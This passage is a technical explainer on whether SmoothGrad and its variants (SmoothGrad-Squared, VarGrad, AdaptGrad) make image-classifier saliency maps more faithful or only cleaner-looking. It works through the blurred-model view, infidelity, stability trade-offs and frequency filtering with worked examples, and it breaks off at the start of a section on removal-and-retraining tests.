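# Does noise averaging make saliency maps more faithful or only cleaner-looking?

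## How noise averaging works and what "faithful" can mean

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class it has learned, such as gazelle or goblet. The class with the highest score is its answer. A saliency map is an attempt to explain one such answer by giving each pixel a number for its importance to the score. People usually view the map as a heatmap beside the image.

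One reason to want such maps is that a classifier can be right for bad reasons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An accurate map of that model would highlight the snow instead of the animal, so it would look wrong to anyone who expected it to highlight the wolf.

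The simplest saliency maps are full of speckle. In 2017 a group at Google proposed reducing it by making many copies of the image with random noise added to each, computing a map for each copy, and averaging the maps. The averaged maps look much cleaner, but tests since then have given mixed results on whether they describe the network any better.

### The maps that go into the average

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $c$ on image $x$. The vanilla gradient is the map

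$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

that is, one partial derivative for each pixel (in a colour image, one for each colour channel of each pixel). A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel would move the score a lot. A negative value means that raising the pixel's value lowers the score. The whole map costs a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation by which networks learn.

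Noise averaging can also be applied to other base methods, two of which recur in the experiments. One is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often plain black, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. It is designed to avoid the problem of saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the derivative at 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened. The gradient therefore makes the input look nearly irrelevant, while Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to it.

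Guided Backprop alters the backward pass instead. Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Guided Backprop discards negative values in the signal as it passes back through each ReLU. The resulting maps are very sharp, but they are no longer derivatives of the score.

### Three ways of combining noisy maps

The method that Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad* goes as follows.

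1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image, adding to every pixel value of each copy an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the base method's map on each copy, for the same class $c$ every time.
4. Take the mean of the $n$ maps, pixel by pixel.

With the vanilla gradient as the base method, the formula is

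$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They state the standard deviation of the noise as a share of the range of pixel values, and found that 10 to 20% gave the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied between images. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 50, which makes the noise easy to see. Averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference to the maps.

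Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, raised the number of noisy copies from 50 to 800 and found that the heatmaps looked stable while individual pixel values kept changing. This variation was over five times larger for an ordinary network than for one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Some variation is expected because the sampling error of a mean shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so using sixteen times as many copies reduces the error fourfold. Fifty copies may therefore be enough for a heatmap that looks stable but too few for a stable ranking of pixels.

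Two variants keep the noisy copies and change the last step. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map, pixel by pixel, before taking the mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i)^2.$$

It has an odd history. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that nobody had published it as a method, yet it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps:

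$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(M_c(x + \epsilon_i) - \hat{M}_c(x)\right)^2.$$

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives an early definition and credits Jaime Smith for the idea.

A short identity ties the three together. Fix one pixel, call its derivatives on the noisy copies $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and let $m$ be their mean. Multiplying out the variance gives

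$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (g_i - m)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum g_i^2 - 2m \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum g_i + m^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum g_i^2 - m^2,$$

because $\frac{1}{n}\sum g_i$ is just $m$ again. Move $m^2$ to the other side and the result is that the mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad, exactly, at every pixel.

Two invented pixels and four noisy copies are enough to show why this matters.

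| Pixel | Derivative on the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first and gives A a score of zero, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank A first. SmoothGrad therefore treats a pixel whose derivative fluctuates widely as noise, but the other two treat it as important, so evidence about one method should not be taken as evidence about all three. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient appears to be small compared with the mean squared gradient. Where the square of the mean is also small, the identity makes SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly the same map, and SmoothGrad-Squared then mostly shows the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is meant to average away. In their removal tests, which delete the top-ranked pixels and retrain the model,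 SmoothGrad's results differ sharply from those of the other two.

The name "SmoothGrad" is also used for different calculations. Sarpong and Commey's main formula takes absolute values inside the average, which would give pixel A a 3 and pixel B a 2, reversing the original method's order. Readers of a "SmoothGrad" result therefore need to check how the code handled the signs. Researchers also dispute what each average measures mathematically. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) deny that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all.

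### Is the speckle real?

Smilkov and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the speckle. The first is that the raw map is right, and pixels scattered seemingly at random across the picture really are central to the network's decision. Smoothing would then discard true information to make a nicer image. The second is that the derivative fluctuates over tiny distances for no reason that matters, so its value at exactly this image is nearly arbitrary. They leaned towards the second explanation, but only as a conjecture. It is plausible because a ReLU network computes a function full of kinks, and nothing in ordinary training pushes its derivatives to vary smoothly.

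Their evidence was a plot of how the derivatives at a single pixel change as a little noise is added to an image. They took one image and one random noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved in a straight line from the clean image to the noisy one. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. They plotted the derivatives with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values, each as a fraction of the largest derivative in the whole image at that point on the line, so that trivially small changes would not look important. The curves fluctuated a good deal, and from this they argued that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point.

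The plot covers one pixel in one image along one direction, so it illustrates the conjecture more than it tests it. It also supports averaging only over differences too small to see, whereas the recommended noise is at least ten times stronger. Averaging over that much noise removes the jitter but also mixes in the network's responses to visibly grainy images, where the network may rely on other features. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the sharpening could have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

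In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that people were building methods on such hypotheses without checking them, and ran a direct test. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels, then trained a network on these images. The patch carries no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the vanilla gradient was still nonzero on the patch. They concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful", but added that this does not make all speckle irrelevant.

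The derivatives on the patch are correct, because small changes to those pixels do change the score. The mistake is to read the map as a list of the pixels that help the network tell a cat from a truck. The experiment is good evidence against reading the raw gradient that way, but it doesn't show whether averaging fixes the problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model, but applies SmoothGrad anyway.

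### Judging by eye

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare against, so they judged the maps themselves by eye. They inspected a random sample of 200 images for visual coherence, meaning that the map highlights the object and not the background, and found SmoothGrad consistently better than the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps but often failed, especially on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two objects, they also checked whether the map for each class highlighted the right object, and again preferred SmoothGrad. Other researchers have since collected ratings from outside participants.

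The 2017 paper shouldn't be faulted for lacking a better measure, and it states plainly that quantitative evaluation was an unsolved problem. But coherence in this sense assumes that the network relies on the object. For the classifier that relied on snow, the wrong map would score higher.

Bansal and colleagues found another reason for caution when they compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with vanilla gradient maps of a second ResNet. The second network was trained to resist malicious changes to its inputs, and its raw gradients already show the outlines of objects. As the number of noisy copies rose, the two sets of maps grew more alike, by a factor of up to 1.4 on a standard measure of image similarity. The researchers took this as a sign that smoothing can mislead, since the networks are different. The evidence is not conclusive, because two networks that learned the same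 task may share features that the speckle had hidden. Still, a map can get cleaner by becoming more like another network's map, and a viewer could not tell this from the map alone.

A saliency map is an array of signed numbers, which someone has to convert into colours. Smilkov and colleagues describe three choices in this conversion that greatly change how the map looks without affecting the network.

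Taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. Their explanation is that the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both matter equally. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign is informative and worth keeping. The choice can also affect whether two maps seem to agree. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found pairs of maps whose pixel rankings correlate well when based on absolute values but not at all when the signs are kept.

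A few pixels have gradients far larger than the rest. Unless these outliers are capped, they stretch the colour scale so much that the map may come out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues set every value above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile, which makes the picture coherent without recomputing the gradients.

Multiplying the saliency map by the image makes the map simpler and sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the map has none. Pixels with the value 0 stay 0 in the product, so if black is 0, a black ball on a white background will never be highlighted, even when the network correctly recognises it. A legitimate argument for multiplying is that in a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ contributes to the total.

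Capping barely changes the ranking of the pixels, apart from creating ties in the top one per cent. Taking absolute values can move a pixel from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and multiplying the map by the image reorders the pixels according to their brightness. Since many numerical tests use only the ranking, some choices that seem to affect only a map's appearance also affect its score.

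### Faithful to what?

Cleanness and faithfulness are different goals for a saliency map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists sparsity, stability and faithfulness as three separate requirements. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others, but "influence" is hard to pin down. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three accepted measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the requirement these measures share is incompletely specified, and that anyone who picks a measure should justify it by the explanation's purpose.

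For noise averaging, four readings matter.

A map could be faithful to the derivative at the image itself. The vanilla gradient is that derivative, including its speckle, so SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies can at best equal it. SmoothGrad can therefore be more faithful only in some other sense.

A map could be faithful to the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the image. One common measure, infidelity, makes random changes to the image, uses the map to predict how much each change will move the score, and averages the squared errors. SmoothGrad is most naturally defended as faithful in this sense, but the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey see the real tension as between fidelity at the image itself and fidelity averaged around it.

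A saliency map could be faithful to the pixels whose loss destroys accuracy. This is close to what people usually mean by "important", but it can differ from what any derivative measures. In the saturation example, the derivative was 0.034, while removing the input lowered the output by 0.993. Redundancy also makes importance harder to test. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the answer "dog", the score may barely change when one dog is deleted or when only that dog is kept, so the same patch looks dispensable on the first test and sufficient on the second.

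Last, a map could be faithful to a cause that the experimenter has planted. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this test for text classifiers, in which the experimenter inserts a known shortcut into the training data, verifies that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Of the senses of "faithful" considered here, this one comes closest to having a right answer. But planted shortcuts tend to be simple and strong, so a map that finds one may still do poorly on the diffuse evidence a network uses to recognise a gazelle.

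## What the averaged gradient measures: the mathematics

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. The result is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose score is the original network's score averaged over the same noise. SmoothGrad is therefore perfectly faithful to the blurred model, but how useful it is for explaining the original network depends on how well the blurred model approximates it.

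### The blurred model

Write $f(x)$ for the score of the class in question, and define

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\epsilon)\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible noise patterns. To estimate $f_\sigma$, one adds noise to the image many times, runs the network on each copy and averages the scores. Now nudge one pixel of $x$. Every noisy copy shifts by the same nudge, so the average score changes by the average of the individual changes:

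$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\right].$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive this from the standard theory of convolution and treat SmoothGrad's finite set of copies as a random sample that estimates the exact average. As the noise level goes to zero, the blurred model approaches the original network and SmoothGrad approaches the vanilla gradient. The kinks in a ReLU network don't cause a problem, because a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on one.

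Some researchers average a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input to make it harder to fool. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that SmoothGrad is the gradient of this averaged classifier. It is therefore an ordinary vanilla gradient for anyone who uses the averaged classifier, but for anyone who uses the original network, it explains a different model from the one they run.

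### One function, four maps

A function of two inputs is enough to see how far apart the maps can be:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2).$$

The score changes steadily with the first input and ripples with the second. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.1 in either direction, but it is steep because it completes a full cycle every 0.126 units. The example uses the point $x_2 = 0$ and a noise level of 0.1.

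The derivatives are 1 and $5\cos(50x_2)$, so the vanilla gradient at this point is (1, 5). SmoothGrad averages $\cos(50\epsilon)$ over Gaussian noise, which gives $e^{-50^2\sigma^2/2} = e^{-12.5}$, about four millionths, so the second entry is nearly zero. SmoothGrad-Squared averages $25\cos^2(50\epsilon)$, which gives 12.5 because a squared cosine averages one half over many cycles.

| Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
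|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.00002 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1 | 12.5 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 12.5 |

The blurred model here is $x_1 + 0.1e^{-12.5}\sin(50x_2)$, which is practically $x_1$. At $x_2 = 0$ it gives exactly the same score as the real function, but their slopes in $x_2$ differ by 5. So even when the network's average score on noisy copies matches its score on the clean image, the averaged gradient can differ from the gradient at that image.

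Although SmoothGrad assigns $x_2$ zero, $x_2$ does affect the score, but not in a consistent direction. Noise of size 0.1 on $x_2$ alone typically moves the score by about 0.07, compared with 0.1 for the same noise on $x_1$. SmoothGrad-Squared overstates $x_2$ instead, rating it 12.5 times as high as $x_1$ even though it moves the score less.

VarGrad's zero for $x_1$ is a more serious problem. In a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ on every noisy copy, so the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad both return $w$, and SmoothGrad-Squared returns the squared weights. VarGrad returns zero at every pixel, whatever the weights are, because the gradient doesn't vary. A linear term inside a larger function also adds nothing to VarGrad. If $x_1$ in the example is changed to $1000x_1$, VarGrad is still (0, 12.5). VarGrad nevertheless does well in tests that remove pixels and retrain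 the network, so that success must come from how real networks curve or from the tests themselves.

### Infidelity, and the size of the change

For a map $\Phi$, Yeh and colleagues define infidelity, the average squared error of its predictions, as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\Phi - \left(f(x) - f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $I$ is the random change, which the evaluator subtracts from the image. The predicted drop in score is $I^\top\Phi$, each pixel's change times its value in the map, summed over all pixels. The remaining term is the actual drop. A lower value is better, and the evaluator can choose which changes to try.

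In the example, change $x_2$ alone by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $s$. The true drop is $0.1\sin(50I)$. The vanilla gradient predicts $5I$ and SmoothGrad predicts practically zero. Working out the averages gives

$$25s^2 - 50s^2e^{-1250s^2} + 0.005\left(1 - e^{-5000s^2}\right)$$

for the vanilla gradient, and only the last term for SmoothGrad.

| Size of change $s$ | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad (noise level 0.1) |
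|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000000007 | 0.000025 |

For a change of size 0.1, SmoothGrad's infidelity is about fifty times lower than the vanilla gradient's. For a change of size 0.001, the vanilla gradient's is several hundred thousand times lower. The two are equal at a size of about 0.024, which would be six grey levels if $x_2$ were a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The function and the maps are the same in every row, so which map is more faithful depends on the size of the change.

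Yeh and colleagues prove in general that, for vanishingly small changes to single pixels, the map with the lowest infidelity is the vanilla gradient. They also give an example in which the vanilla gradient is zero for an input that affects the output. Their function of two inputs $a$ and $b$ rises in alternating bands, with gradient (1, 0) in one band and (0, 1) in the next. At $a = 20$, $b = 11.9$, the gradient is (1, 0), but raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the function from 16 to 18. Averaged over a very wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this rise of 2.

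This comparison doesn't apply to SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Their values are squared slopes without a sign, so multiplying them by a pixel's change doesn't predict how the score changes. Good infidelity results for SmoothGrad therefore don't apply to them.

### SmoothGrad as the best straight line

SmoothGrad has a second description that needs no gradients. LIME, a widely used explanation method, perturbs the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version for continuous inputs that draws Gaussian copies around $x$ and fits a linear function to the scores by least squares. They prove that with enough copies its slopes equal SmoothGrad's. For each pixel $i$, both come to

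$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\left(f(a), a_i\right)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy. The value is the covariance between the pixel and the score, divided by the variance of the noise. In the worked example, the noise spreads $x_2$ over several cycles of the ripple, and the best straight line through several cycles of a wave is flat.

With Gaussian changes to all pixels, infidelity is the error of a linear fit that has to pass through the score at the original image. Because the noise averages zero, that constraint doesn't change the best slopes. So when the evaluator's changes are Gaussian with noise level $\sigma$, SmoothGrad at the same $\sigma$ is mathematically guaranteed to have the lowest infidelity of any possible map. An infidelity test with that noise therefore can't count as independent evidence for SmoothGrad.

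The best-fitting line may still fit poorly. In the example, with noise of 0.1 on both inputs, the score's variance is 0.015, and SmoothGrad's line leaves 0.005 of that unexplained.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) derive SmoothGrad by fitting a linear model to the function's gradients instead of its values. The mean of the gradients, which is SmoothGrad, is the single vector that fits them with the least squared error. The error that remains at each pixel is the variance of the gradients, which is VarGrad. On this view, VarGrad is highest at the pixels where SmoothGrad's linear description fits worst. That could be useful to know, but it doesn't measure importance. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a blank VarGrad map is the correct result for it.

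Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over the whole input space. This bound is large when the function is strongly curved.

Their experiments used small networks on tabular data, predicting life expectancy from 20 features of each country and repayment of a home equity loan from 24 features of each applicant. They disturbed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient did best when the disturbance was Gaussian noise, while the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, did best when features were set to zero. SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient gave similar explanations on this data,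 so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is better. It does show that the choice of disturbance can determine how methods rank.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that one local explanation from a common method is uninformative about a function unless the user already knows something about that function, for instance that it is simple or robust. For example, the map (1, 0) fits $x_1$ alone, $x_1$ plus a ripple, and infinitely many other functions.

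### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Yeh and colleagues have a theorem about smoothing that covers any base method and any kind of change. Let $\Phi_k$ be the average of a map over neighbouring inputs, weighted by some noise distribution $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{the average of } \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, z) \text{ over neighbours } z.$$

Both constants are ratios with the same denominator, the average squared error in predicting the score drop at $x$ from each neighbour's map. The numerator of $C_1$ measures how much the true score drop varies between neighbours, so $C_1$ is small when the maps vary a lot but the function's responses vary little. The numerator of $C_2$ is the squared error that remains after averaging the neighbours' predictions. $C_2$ never exceeds 1, and it is small when some predictions are too high and others too low,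 so their errors cancel.

Smoothing is certain to give lower infidelity than the neighbours' average when the fraction is below 1. Yeh and colleagues state the condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, but that is too loose, because the proof divides by $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, which is positive only when $C_1$ is below a quarter. The neighbours' average can also differ from the infidelity at the image itself, though Yeh and colleagues say the two are usually very close.

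We can apply the theorem to the worked example. For changes of size 0.1 to $x_2$, $C_1$ is about 0.18 and $C_2$ about 0.11, which makes the fraction 0.69. Smoothing must therefore cut infidelity by at least about a third, and the actual reduction is much larger. For changes of size 0.001, $C_1$ is close to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, and smoothing makes infidelity worse.

Their measurements cover three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

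| Images and type of change | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, change to a noisy black image | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, removal of squares | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, removal of squares | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, removal of squares | 0.25 | 0.24 |

In the three tests that remove squares, the maps were first multiplied by the image. SmoothGrad did better in all three, but its gain was tiny on ImageNet, the collection closest to its usual use. The scores are averages over 50 images, reported without margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence. A map built to minimise infidelity for removed squares scored 0.04 on ImageNet, so much lower infidelity was possible. Smoothing left Guided Backprop's infidelity on ImageNet at 0.15.

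The noise was uniform within 0.2 of each pixel value, not Gaussian. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled each map by the factor that suited it best, so the scores reflect the proportions within a map and not its overall scale. Both kinds of change are large, and the worked example favours smoothing when changes are large.

Two further experiments fit the theory well. When Yeh and colleagues increased the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then rose, so more smoothing is not always better. They also tested a network trained to resist malicious changes to its input, whose gradients vary less from point to point. Its vanilla gradient had an infidelity of 0.36, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary network on the same test. Smoothing lowered this only to 0.35, because smoothing helps when the gradient is erratic and this network's gradient mostly wasn't.

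### Stability, and distance from the vanilla gradient

Ye and Farnia (2024) view smoothing less favourably in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, where they define fidelity differently. They study how two quantities change as the noise level grows.

A saliency method is stable if it gives similar maps for two networks that learn the same task from different samples of images. Ye and Farnia bound how much a map's error can change when one training image is swapped for another. Their bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for the vanilla gradient times a factor proportional to $1/\sigma^p$, with $0 < p < 1$, so it shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. The exponent $p$ depends on the learning rate and on how sharply the training loss curves.

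Fidelity error, in their sense, is the distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed one. For SmoothGrad they prove that it is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. They conclude that smoothing buys stability at the price of fidelity.

The mathematics does not establish that conclusion, because both results are upper bounds, and a quantity need not rise when its upper bound does. For a linear model, for example, the distance is zero at every noise level. A bound of this form also cannot hold for plain ReLU units. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so even the faintest noise moves the averaged slope there to one half. The case for a trade-off rests more on the experiments, in which the distance grew steadily with the noise on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

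To measure stability, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images. Averaging over noise at 15% of the pixel range raised the maps' structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) from 0.163 to 0.227. The overlap between each map's 500 highest-ranked pixels, as a share of all the pixels on either list, rose from 0.061 to 0.122, or from roughly 57 shared pixels to 109.

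Pairs of networks with different training recipes or architectures mostly followed the same pattern, with exceptions on SSIM. For a Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt, two newer types of image network, smoothing left the SSIM of the vanilla maps unchanged at 0.201 and lowered that of the Integrated Gradients maps from 0.268 to 0.242. The overlap of the top pixels rose in every comparison.

The rise could come from shared features that the speckle had hidden, or simply from blur, as could the growing similarity that Bansal and colleagues saw between two networks' maps. Yeh and colleagues note that the most stable explanation is a constant map, which carries no information. The rise in top-pixel overlap is some evidence that blur isn't the only cause, since losing detail need not put the peaks in the same places. Even after smoothing, though, the two networks' maps share fewer than half of their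 top 500 pixels.

Distance from the vanilla gradient is a poor general measure of infidelity, because the vanilla gradient's own distance is zero and smoothing can only increase it. In the worked example, SmoothGrad is at a distance of 5 from the vanilla gradient, yet it predicts the effect of changes of size 0.1 about fifty times better. The measure is fair if the aim is to know the derivative at this exact image. Ye and Farnia recommend fidelity for debugging a particular misclassification, and stability for using a network to learn about the world, as when researchers look for signs of anaemia in photographs of the retina.

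### What the noise filters out

The worked example has a single ripple, but we can treat a network's score as a sum of many waves along each pixel's value, some slow and some fast. A wave of height $A$ and frequency $\omega$, $A\sin(\omega x)$, has a slope of up to $A\omega$, so the gradient amplifies fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies that slope by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, which suppresses them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the combination as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. For SmoothGrad, the combined factor $\omega e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$ is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$.

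The noise level therefore determines what the map shows. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the filter peaks at a frequency of 10 and removes the ripple at 50. At $\sigma = 0.01$ it peaks at 100 and keeps most of the ripple, so SmoothGrad becomes (1, 4.4) and $x_2$ ranks first again.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can also reverse its ranking of pixels when $\sigma$ changes. For example, suppose the height of the ripple is reduced from 0.1 to 0.024. With almost no noise, the average squared slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 1.44, so $x_2$ ranks higher. At $\sigma = 0.1$ they are 1 and 0.72, so $x_1$ ranks higher. The researchers suggest either setting the noise level by a fixed rule or averaging SmoothGrad-Squared over many noise levels.

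Their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared is less reliable. It implies that noise damps fast waves in the squared map just as it does in SmoothGrad, which would make the $x_2$ entry of the worked example vanish at $\sigma = 0.1$. Direct calculation gives 12.5, because $25\cos^2(50x_2)$ equals $12.5 + 12.5\cos(100x_2)$ and noise removes only the second term. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore still responds to ripples that SmoothGrad filters out.

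Researchers disagree about whether the fast component is worth keeping. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) regard the high frequencies in gradient maps as artifacts. They filter them out with a cut-off chosen for each network architecture and report consistently better results for gradient-based methods. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the high frequencies reflect the network's real reliance on fine detail. They say SmoothGrad explains a smoother substitute for the network, and they call the resulting discrepancy an explanation gap.

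They rounded the ReLU's corner to varying degrees in otherwise identical networks, trained the networks in the same way on several image collections, and found that rounder corners gave less grainy vanilla maps. This is good evidence that the grain is part of the function the network computes, not an error in measuring it. But the grain may still matter little to the network's answer. The ripple in the worked example is a real part of $f$, yet it never moves the score by more than 0.1. It is reasonable to filter out the ripple when predicting the effect of large changes, but not when studying the network's response to tiny ones.

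Seo and colleagues expand SmoothGrad as a Taylor series, which gives the vanilla gradient plus a sum of higher-order derivatives, each multiplied by a power of $\sigma$. They find no separate smoothing term in the series, and this is their ground for denying that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. But the series as a whole is the smoothing. For the $x_2$ entry of the worked example it runs

$$5\left(1 - 12.5 + 78.1 - 325.5 + \dots\right),$$

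and its full sum is $5e^{-12.5}$, the blurred slope. Stopping after the first correction would give −57.5, so at this noise level the first few terms say nothing useful about the total.

The expansion also requires a function with higher derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and every derivative beyond the first is zero inside each piece, so a series taken at the image would wrongly make SmoothGrad equal to the vanilla gradient. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are not smooth everywhere but reply that smooth functions can approximate them closely. Their result for VarGrad holds up better. The gradient at the image drops out of its series, which agrees with the blank map for linear models.

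### Noise beyond the pixel range

The blurred model averages the network's score over images that contain pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel has the lowest valid value, so Gaussian noise pushes it out of range about half the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often noise produces invalid values in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, using 1,000 ImageNet images, 50 noisy copies of each, and noise at 20% of the pixel range. Every image was affected, and 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range.

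The proposed remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range and a fully black or white one gets none. If those noise levels are held fixed, the result is still the gradient of a blurred model, but the blur is uneven. There is no blur along the direction of a black pixel, so any ripple there remains in the map.

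Zhou, Wang and their colleagues attribute the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps, no matter how many copies one averages, to out-of-range values. Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because AdaptGrad also changes the total amount of noise and where it falls. They judged the maps mostly by appearance and by sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is. On VGG16, an older image network, sparseness was 0.542 for the vanilla gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. They did not measure infidelity or test the maps by removing pixels, so the evidence that AdaptGrad's maps are cleaner is stronger than the evidence that they are more faithful.

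## Removing pixels and retraining: the ROAR experiments

A removal test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much accuracy the network loses. If the map ranks pixels correctly, the loss should be large. In the best-known test of this kind, SmoothGrad's ranking is worse than a random one, but squaring the maps before averaging them gives a ranking far better than random.

### Why retrain at all

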